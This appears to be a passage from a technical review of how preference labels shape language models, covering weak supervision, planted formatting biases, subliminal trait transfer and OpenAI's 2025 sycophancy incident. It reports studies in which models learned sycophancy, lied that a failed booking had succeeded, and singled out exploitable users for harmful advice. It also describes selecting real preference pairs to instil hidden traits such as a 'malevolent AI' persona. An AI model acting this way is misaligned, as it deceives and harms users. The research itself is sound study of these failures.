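Using answers from more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and paired answers from different tiers, still without a judge. This raised the average score of three of the four trained models by up to 1.2 points compared with using a single pair of models, but the results stayed well below those from judge-labeled data. For a developer who can pay for some judging, Olmo 3's mixture of size labels and judge labels looks safer than either kind alone.

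### Labels written by a weaker model

A small model can also supply the labels themselves, for a larger model to learn to predict. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the result. They then measured how far the student got from its supervisor's performance toward that of an identical model trained on correct labels:

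$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap between that model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct labels. Adding a loss term that rewards confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues argue that a large model already has much of the ability these tasks require, so the labels mainly need to indicate which task to perform.

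Burns and colleagues also trained large reward models on small models' labels for comparisons of ChatGPT answers. These students recovered much less of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on ground-truth labels, and even the best method left them far below that large model. The researchers concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to models that people can't evaluate.

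A student can outperform its supervisor only if it doesn't learn all of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of errors in the weak labels in a simplified test with linear classifiers. When the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, the student could reproduce its mistakes and did no better than the supervisor. When the mistakes were random changes to correct labels, the student came close to the ceiling.

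Because the predictable errors did the harm, generalizing from small models to people is risky. Burns and colleagues point out that their students may have lacked the features needed to imitate a small model's mistakes. A model trained on human writing may copy human mistakes more easily. Their students had also been exposed to plenty of competent human work before training, which could make the right answers artificially easy to bring out.

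Similarity between supervisor and student matters for the same reason. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that students gained more from weak labels when the two models made less similar mistakes. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would make this benefit harder to get. In delta learning, though, similarity between the two models that write the responses can help. In Geng and colleagues' logistic regression, the danger comes from overlap between the teachers' errors and the student's own.

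### Dividing a budget between cheap and good labels

Developers can usually buy some good labels as well as many weak ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how best to divide a fixed budget between the two. They priced a correct label at 1 unit and a weak label from a 0.5-billion-parameter model at 0.1 units. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones.

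On average across five yes-or-no classification tasks, spending the whole budget on weak labels worked best for budgets of up to 64 units. A mixture of weak and correct labels was best at 256 and 512 units, and correct labels alone were best from 1,024 units up. A second set of results shows the transition in more detail for three of the tasks.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Weak labels as a share of spending |
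|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% | About half |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% | About 4% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0% |

Here the best mixture at 1,025 units still included some weak labels, but they took up so little of the budget that the two sets of results barely conflict.

A developer with very little money can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so ten weak labels are more useful than one correct one. Once the model has learned nearly all it can from weak labels, additional money is better spent on correct ones. When the budget covers enough correct labels to finish training, weak labels no longer help.

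Random errors would be less likely to produce this last stage. If weak labels are a tenth of the price and their errors are random, they should be the better buy at any budget as long as fewer than 34% are wrong. This is because 1/(1−2ε)², the number of weak labels with error rate ε needed to match one correct label, reaches 10 only at that rate. But a small model's errors follow patterns, and buying more of its labels doesn't remove them. When Mallen and Belrose used a better supervisor with 4 billion parameters, weak labels alone did better and mixing in correct ones mattered less.

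Larger student models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between 256 and 1,024 correct labels elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do the same for the 8B model. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only 10 correct labels, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepts, so weak labels were never worth using. The service may have helped in ways unrelated to model size, but the results suggest that as models grow, good labels become the better buy at smaller budgets.

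Accuracy also depends on how a developer uses the labels. With a budget of 65 units, placing two weakly labeled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75%. With 257 units, getting correct labels for the examples on which the model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%.

These budgets may not apply to preference training. Mallen and Belrose tested only classification, on questions much like those in the training data, and they note that tasks with many possible outputs may be harder. Unlike a classifier, a policy can also drift toward answers whose weak labels are too favorable. The tasks also had right answers that the large models had mostly learned already, so a few correct labels were enough to get the models to give them. But preferences about tone, detail or risk depend on whose standard the developer wants to follow, which a model can't learn from its earlier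 training alone.

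## A judge's irrelevant tastes passed on through labels

Olmo 3's preference data made the model more sycophantic because the two models that wrote the answers differed in sycophancy. A judge can also pass on its habits by choosing between another model's answers. Ordinary labels mix these habits with real judgments of quality, so researchers have introduced biases of known size and direction and measured their effect on the trained model.

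### Bold text and lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first measured how much formatting affects existing judges' preferences. They collected answers from seven chat models, picked out those that contained a given format, such as bold text, a list or an emoji, and made a second version of each without it. This gave them 200 pairs per format, differing only in that format. A judge unaffected by formatting should favor each version about half the time. Counting each tie as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo favored the formatted version in 89.5% of pairs for bold text, 86.75% for emoji and 75.75% for lists.

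They then planted a preference of this kind in reward models. They built a base set of about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored several answers to each prompt. The answers in each pair had clearly different scores, and neither contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in formatting, always labeling the formatted version as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favored the formatted version in the test pairs.

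| Pairs added | Share of the base set | Favors bold text, after adding bold pairs | Favors lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

With 200 test pairs, chance can move these figures by about seven points either way, so the 57.5% in the first row is barely distinguishable from the 50% that indifference would give. The rise to 88% is far too large to be chance.

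The percentages show how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much. Since the two versions have the same wording, even a tiny bonus for bold text would make the formatted one win every comparison. We can't tell from the table alone whether the bonus is large enough to change which answer scores higher when the answers differ in quality.

### Why 500 pairs are enough

Suppose the reward model adds a bonus b to the score of any answer with bold text. If neither answer in a pair has bold text, b has no effect on the predicted label, so the 71,600 base pairs don't affect b. Only the 500 added pairs do. The model gives each of their labels a probability of σ(b), which keeps rising with b, so no finite value of b fits best and the bonus grows until training ends.

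The identical wording in the added pairs also helps, because formatting is the only difference that training can credit for the label. In an ordinary pair, the label could also reflect accuracy, tone or length, and training spreads the credit over all the differences between the answers.

The bonus would be smaller if the base set also contained contrary evidence, such as ordinary pairs in which one answer had bold text and the bold answer won half the time.

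| Ordinary pairs with bold text in one answer | Bold wins, including the 500 added pairs | Fitted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 20,000 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

Every row includes the same 500 slanted pairs. Their effect depends on how many other pairs bear on bold text, and hardly at all on the size of the whole dataset. Zhang and colleagues removed all of those other pairs, which made their reward model unusually easy to bias. A developer whose data contain many lists in both good and bad answers has some protection against a few hundred slanted labels about lists, but not against slanted labels about a feature that seldom appears.

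### From the reward model to the policy

Zhang and colleagues then used four of their reward models to train policies. One reward model was trained on the base set alone, and the other three on the base set plus bold pairs, list pairs or both. For the first test, Llama-3-8B-it wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. All four policies used bold text and lists more often after training, and the size of the increase depended on the reward model's bias. Their use rose even with the reward model trained without formatted answers, so the added pairs explain only part of the increase.

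Taking the best and worst of five answers increases the effect of a small scoring bonus. Say half of the answers contain a list, a list adds 0.5 to the score, and the scores otherwise follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the developer compared two random answers, 57% of the winners would contain a list. With five answers, 64% of the best ones contain a list, compared with 36% of the worst. DPO can greatly amplify a contrast of this size, and it can also carry a formatting preference beyond anything in its training pairs, as it did with the bold headings.

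A second test compared ordinary DPO with methods that keep collecting new answers during training. Each method started from a version of Llama 3 8B that used less formatting, and each drew on the same 60,000 prompts. Online DPO went through the prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with the latest policy generating new answers each time. After the first round, the policy used formatting about as heavily as one trained by ordinary DPO on all 60,000 prompts, and the later rounds increased it further. PPO also produced more formatting than ordinary DPO.

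Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a biased reward model more efficiently because they keep exploring. This fits the earlier evidence on repeated optimization against a fixed scorer, but differences in the KL penalty may also have contributed. Online DPO measured the penalty from a new starting point in each round, so the policy could move further overall. PPO began with a penalty weight of 0.01, while DPO used 0.1.

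### Correcting a bias that someone has noticed

The simplest remedy is to delete every pair that contains the suspect format. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on data with the usual amount of formatting, they had to delete 57% of the pairs. The preference for bold text and lists disappeared, but the reward model got worse at everything else.

Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, whose sum has to fit the labels. An extra term in the loss pushes the quality output toward zero correlation with the number of bold words or list items, and the format output toward a high correlation. After training, the developer discards the format output. Bold text appears in under 2% of answers, so many training batches contain none, which makes the correlation meaningless. Grouping the pairs by format and skipping the extra term for batches that lack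 the format solved this.

| Reward model | Favors bold | Favors lists | RewardBench: hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two outputs | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

The two-output design comes from ODIN, a method for correcting length bias, which was the first bias of this kind to attract much attention. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists other early attempts to correct it, such as balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers or subtracting a penalty for length.

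Reward models' bias toward longer answers has been hard to remove. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.533 with answer length, although the paper reports no explicit preference for length in the training data. The paper's method lowered this to 0.468, the best result among the methods compared but still a small improvement. Some of the remaining correlation may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better.

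A better test holds correctness fixed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer of about 170 words, and a padded correct answer of about 480. All five models had a length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

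Fein and colleagues corrected this inside the finished reward model. They averaged the model's internal state h over long answers and over concise ones and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed the part of every internal state that lies along p before the model computes its score:

$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This narrowed the gap both for models that rewarded length and for those that penalized it, without a significant loss of accuracy on a general test. The same method reduced a bias against hedging. Before the correction, opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method didn't work well for sycophancy or for preferences about the writing style of particular language models, probably because no single direction captures them.

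Correcting one bias can also make another worse. One reward model favored lists in 68.5% of Zhang and colleagues' test pairs. After further training on data meant to remove several other biases, the resulting model, OffsetBias, favored lists in 84% of pairs. More recent work therefore treats several biases together. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, covers length, paragraph breaks, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. But these methods can help only after someone suspects a bias and finds a way to measure it.

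### A judge told to love cats

A model can pass on a preference through text that has no visible connection to it. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called subliminal learning. In one example, a language model with a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls. The effect was unreliable when the two models came from different base models, which suggests that the lists contained patterns specific to one model rather than any general meaning.

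The biased model wrote the training data in those experiments, but in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) it only chose between answers. An ordinary copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five different continuations for each of many number sequences. A second copy, acting as the judge, computed how probable each continuation was under a system prompt stating that it loved cats, and again under a neutral prompt. The continuation whose probability rose most with the cat prompt became the preferred answer, and the one whose probability rose least, or fell most, became the rejected one.

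They trained the first copy with DPO on 30,000 of these pairs and asked it, in many wordings, to choose its favorite among five animals. They also trained a second model on the same pairs with every label reversed, and a control model on labels from a judge with no cat prompt. The table shows changes in a score based on the probability of choosing the animal.

| Judge's animal | Judge's labels, compared with control | Reversed labels, compared with control | Total difference |
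|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 | 13.3 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 | 13.2 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 | 1.4 |

The reversed labels are the most convincing part of this experiment. The models were trained on the same numbers either way, so the labels must account for the difference between the models. However, the effect for pandas was close to zero, and imitating the preferred lists without DPO gave total differences of only 1.2 to 2.3.

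Magistrali and colleagues report that the preference can grow if the trained model writes new lists and goes through the process again. With imitation, it grew for all three animals, but with DPO all three differences shrank. The cat difference, for instance, fell from 13.3 to 8.2.

Developers also wouldn't normally use a judge like this one. Subtracting the neutral probabilities removes almost everything that usually decides a judge's choice and leaves only the effect of the cat prompt. Magistrali and colleagues therefore tried another judge, which read two lists and named the one that better matched its "inner preferences". If its labels had passed on the preference, models trained on them should have favored the animal more than models trained on the reversed labels did in well over half of the questions. The figures were 0% with the cat prompt, 12% with the lion prompt and 34% with the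 panda prompt, so any effect was in the opposite direction. With a judge whose weights already contained the preference, the figures were 84% for lions and 62% for pandas, but only 2% for cats.

### Judges' scores in reinforcement learning

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's preference still passes to the policy when a neutral judge's scores aren't subtracted. They used group relative policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. The policy writes eight attempts at each prompt, the judge scores them, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. The policies were small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, writing invented words or decimal numbers. In the main experiments, the judge was a copy of the same model, either given a prompt about loving an animal or trained further to prefer it. The reward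 was the probability the judge gave to the text.

Training changes a model's preferences among animals for many reasons unrelated to the judge. Kim and Choi therefore trained pairs of policies from the same starting weights, with each policy's judge favoring a different animal, for example elephants for one and tigers for the other. They then measured how far apart the two policies moved in how strongly they preferred one animal's name to the other's.

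Combining two policies, two kinds of judge, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals gave 48 settings. Two were excluded because the starting model produced too little valid text. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policies moved toward their own judge's animal by a statistically reliable amount, using a threshold at which about one in 20 such findings should be false. Ten remained under a stricter correction, which used a looser threshold of one in 10.

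The effect is very small. In a typical case, the odds of one name over the other differed between the two policies by a factor of about 1.07. If the tiger judge's policy gave the two names equal probability, the elephant judge's policy would give "elephant" 51.7%. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in 12 settings. The choice of animal seemed to shift in two of them, but neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for the 12 tests.

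The preference was a small part of the scores because two judges that prefer different animals mostly agree. Between 96 and 99.6% of a judge's effect was common to both. In two settings, Kim and Choi gave both policies the average of the two judges' scores, which removed only the difference between the judges. The policies still changed as much as before, but no longer toward either animal. This had to happen if the measurements were sound, because both policies now had the same reward, and it confirms that the earlier gap came from the judges' scores. In another test, replacing the eight scores with their ranks made no detectable difference, which suggests that plain comparisons could also pass on the preference.

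Much of what reached the policy was the effect of having a certain word in the prompt, which may not count as a preference. Judges given an animal's name favored invented words that shared letters with it. With numbers, each animal name made the judge lean toward larger or smaller values, regardless of the animal's size. Telling the judge to hate the animal left this leaning largely unchanged. In six settings that Kim and Choi repeated with different prompts, a measurable shift toward the animal followed in five when the judge was told to love it, in three when it was told to hate it, and in two when it was only given text about the animal.

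Judges built on other models also showed traces of the animal in their scores, but on different pieces of text. Their leanings correlated at most 0.12 with those of a judge built on the policy's own model. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a judge of the other model family in any of the 46 settings, and none from judges with 8 billion parameters, including those from the policy's own family. Effects this small are easy to miss, so some transfer may still have occurred.

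Kim and Choi then replaced the animals with manners of speaking. They told some judges to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, and told the paired judges to love the opposite or a neutral manner. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. By the end of training, six of twelve settings showed a reliable shift, four toward the judge's manner and two away from it. The policy's implied choices between the two manners moved by at most one percentage point.

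### Hidden traits in ordinary preference data

Lists of numbers are an artificial case, and ordinary text may let a hidden trait cross from one model family to another. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, describe a way to find real preference pairs that together teach an unrelated trait. They start from an approximation for the probability of a response r to a prompt p under a system prompt s:

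$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r),\, \phi(s) \rangle$$

Here ψ turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, φ turns the system prompt into another, and the brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Almost every response, whatever its subject, then has a slight positive or negative association with a system prompt such as "always answer in Spanish". Aden-Ali and colleagues measure how much the system prompt raises a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one, and keep the pairs with the largest increases.

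Weak associations add up because they all point in the same direction. Suppose the trait contributes 0.01 per pair, while everything else contributes a random amount of about 1. Over 100 pairs, the trait adds up to 1, while the random amounts partly cancel and add up to about 10 in a random direction. Over 25,000 pairs, the trait adds up to 250 and the rest to about 158. Models trained on the selected pairs answered in a language that appeared nowhere in the data, or took on a different persona, and the same pairs also worked on models from other families.

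Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, repeated this with more worrying traits. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model a system prompt describing either an extreme flatterer or an AI that wants to hurt people, and used it to select 25,000 of 740,000 real preference pairs. They shortened every response to 20 tokens and trained five models on the pairs with DPO. The intended trait increased in all five models, including ones from the Llama and Qwen families, relative to training on random pairs. Nobody had changed a label, so checking the labels for mistakes would not have revealed the problem.

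Hu and colleagues also found a way to detect such traits before training. They search for the system prompt that would make the recorded preferences most probable, then read it. For almost every model they tested, at least one of three searches found a prompt that clearly pointed to the hidden trait, while random pairs almost always gave generic prompts. One search on the harmful data produced a prompt that begins by asking the model to imagine being "a malevolent AI". The method was less reliable on lists of numbers written by models whose bias came from direct changes to their internal activations rather than from a prompt. Hu and colleagues also tested only data built to contain a trait.

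The sycophancy in Olmo 3 arose without anyone selecting for it. When Blank and colleagues used the selection method to pick the most sycophantic part of the size-labeled pairs, training on those pairs made the model hardly more sycophantic than training on a random part. The method did work on the older Tülu 2.5 data. One likely reason for the difference is that a single pair of models wrote all the size-labeled answers, so any large sample of them carries the signal. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO, so the problem isn't specific to DPO's loss.

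### Random flips by comparison

Random flips don't give a model this kind of preference, even at far higher rates. Gao and colleagues' policies still improved on their starting model with 45% of labels flipped, and Wu's smaller reward model lost only 0.9 points of accuracy with 10% of labels swapped. The 500 bold pairs were 0.7% of the data but raised the preference for bold text by 30 points. These figures measure different things, because flips weaken what the model learns about quality in general, while a model with a strong preference for bold text could still rank most ordinary pairs correctly. A test of overall accuracy could therefore miss this bias even if it detected the effect of the flips.

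If the labels on those same 500 pairs had been random instead of slanted, bold text would have won about 250 of them, give or take 22, and the fitted bonus would almost certainly have been between −0.18 and 0.18. When every label favors bold text, the fitted bonus has no limit. Flipping 40% of the slanted labels at random would still leave bold text with 300 wins out of 500 and a bonus of 0.41.

In the experiments with numbers, a flip rate has no clear meaning, because a careful rater would have no reason to prefer either list. The cat judge's labels carry no more information about quality than coin tosses, which corresponds to a flip rate of 50%. But the judge's labels all push the policy toward cats, while coin tosses would push it away from them about as often as toward them. Flipping 40% of the judge's labels at random would cut the average push to a fifth, so 30,000 labels would still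 move the policy toward cats about as much as 6,000 unflipped ones.

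## Two reward errors in ChatGPT: user approval and creature words

OpenAI has described two reward errors that nobody planted or knew to look for, unlike the biases researchers planted in the experiments on bold text and cats. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. Later that year, ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins far more often, and OpenAI eventually traced the increase to a reward for a playful style.

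### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained right away. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention that ChatGPT told a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

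The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

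OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". It thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account: OpenAI's teams concluded they had put too much weight on the exchanges users liked.

The new reward is unlikely to explain all of the sycophancy. OpenAI reverted to a version from late March, but that version was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The best test would be to retrain the April update without the thumbs reward, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

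### Clicks as labels

A thumbs-up rates one answer, whereas a preference label compares two, but the difference may not matter much. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta split the pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data into single answers marked good or bad. A reward model trained on these was only about 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than one trained on the original comparisons.

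Clicks are attractive because they cost almost nothing and come from the people who use the product. They are also often informative, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that, among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-percentage-point higher share of thumbs-down clicks was associated with 7% lower odds of still using it a week later.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model to predict another kind of click, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets one. They used this reward model, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

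| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The policy learned to say goodbye because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to have one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

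Most good answers never get a heart, so a missing heart is weak evidence about quality. A million examples can make up for much of that weakness, but they can't correct for the fact that people click the heart more often on warm answers and farewells.

Clicks can favor agreement for similar reasons. Users who hold a mistaken belief may not notice that an answer endorsing it is wrong. Users also tend to click soon after reading, before acting on any advice. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

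An earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), shows that training on user approval can teach a model to deceive and manipulate people. The researchers trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see the error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, the model gave therapy-like advice, and only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. It learned to recognize those users from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. The researchers designed these users to be exploitable, so the experiment can't show how common such feedback is, but it does show that bias in a few people's ratings can matter even if most ratings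 are sound. Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to detect the change in the model's behavior.

### Why the A/B tests looked good

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automatic tests and has experts talk with the model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing them with other users on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and how much they use ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the April test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

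That test had the same error as the training signal. Suppose users' approval rises by 1 for each unit of quality and by 0.5 for each unit of flattery. An update that adds one unit of flattery and loses 0.2 units of quality then gains 0.3 in approval. Training on approval pushes the model toward this change, and the A/B test shows an improvement of 0.3. Testing more users would measure the 0.3 more precisely but would not reveal the lost quality. Held-out labels from the raters who always picked the longer answer had the same flaw.

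Han and colleagues built a release check with the same limitation. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. Judged by hearts alone, though, the version that kept saying goodbye was the best of the three. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

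A/B tests are better at catching a reward model that has drifted away from what users like. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 versions of a social chatbot at Meta, describes such a case. Meta's reward model rated the twelfth version's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% on internal prompts. In the A/B test, one measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The test exposed the reward model's mistake because users didn't share it, but it would not have exposed a bias toward flattery, which users might well share.

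The experts who talked with GPT-4o were a more independent check. Some of them told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns like these block a release even when the A/B results look good.

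### How strongly people reward agreement

Before the incident, Sharma and colleagues had found in 2023 that raters tended to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities (cited in Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*). *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

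Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far an answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the alternative did, and how often it agreed less. The last column gives the difference between these two rates, in percentage points, when the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict.

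| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Crowd workers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement is modest overall, and some of it is deserved, but Chatbot Arena is an exception. On this public website, people compare answers from two models, usually to their own questions. Of the three datasets, its votes are the most similar to ChatGPT's clicks. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. The Arena result is consistent with this, but the datasets also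 differ in their questions and the models that wrote the answers.

Even a modest preference can have a large effect under hard optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, a lead of 0.36 in Bradley–Terry score. Suppose agreement by itself raised an answer's score by that much, even when the user was wrong, and the starting policy agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective would then agree with them 34% of the time at β = 0.5 and 90% of the time at β = 0.1.

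Real reward models favor agreement on only some prompts. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made the policy agree with the user's mistake more often on those prompts and less often on the others. An average over all the prompts could therefore hide the harm that optimization does on a sizable group of them.

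Experiments with conversations show a clearer preference for approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that treated their actions as justified and one that treated them as unjustified. People rated the first version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. It also left them more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. Neither version was neutral, so some of the preference could be a dislike of criticism.

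In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their preference is real, so a thumbs-up for a sycophantic answer is an error if the label is meant to record good advice, but not if it is meant to record what users enjoy. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users missed the old model's personality, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026).

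### Sycophancy before preference training

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference labels. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied three tests to three open models after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

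In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the answer depends on the behavior. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted their answers toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every model with later training gave in more often than the model it started from. In Yang and colleagues' test, even the models without later training often gave in, perhaps because the simulated user went on to offer arguments and citations.

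These results make it more plausible that GPT-4o was sycophantic before the thumbs reward, but they don't show that the reward was harmless. Two of Yang and colleagues' three models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, learned from preference data labeled mainly by language-model judges or by model size. Neither study tested a reward based on clicks.

### A reward for a nerdy style

The second incident began in November 2025, when users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 that ChatGPT had become too familiar. OpenAI looked into the chatbot's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, some users complained of goblins in "almost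 every conversation", as Gizmodo reported, and OpenAI investigated again.

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Responses with this personality made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without that setting.

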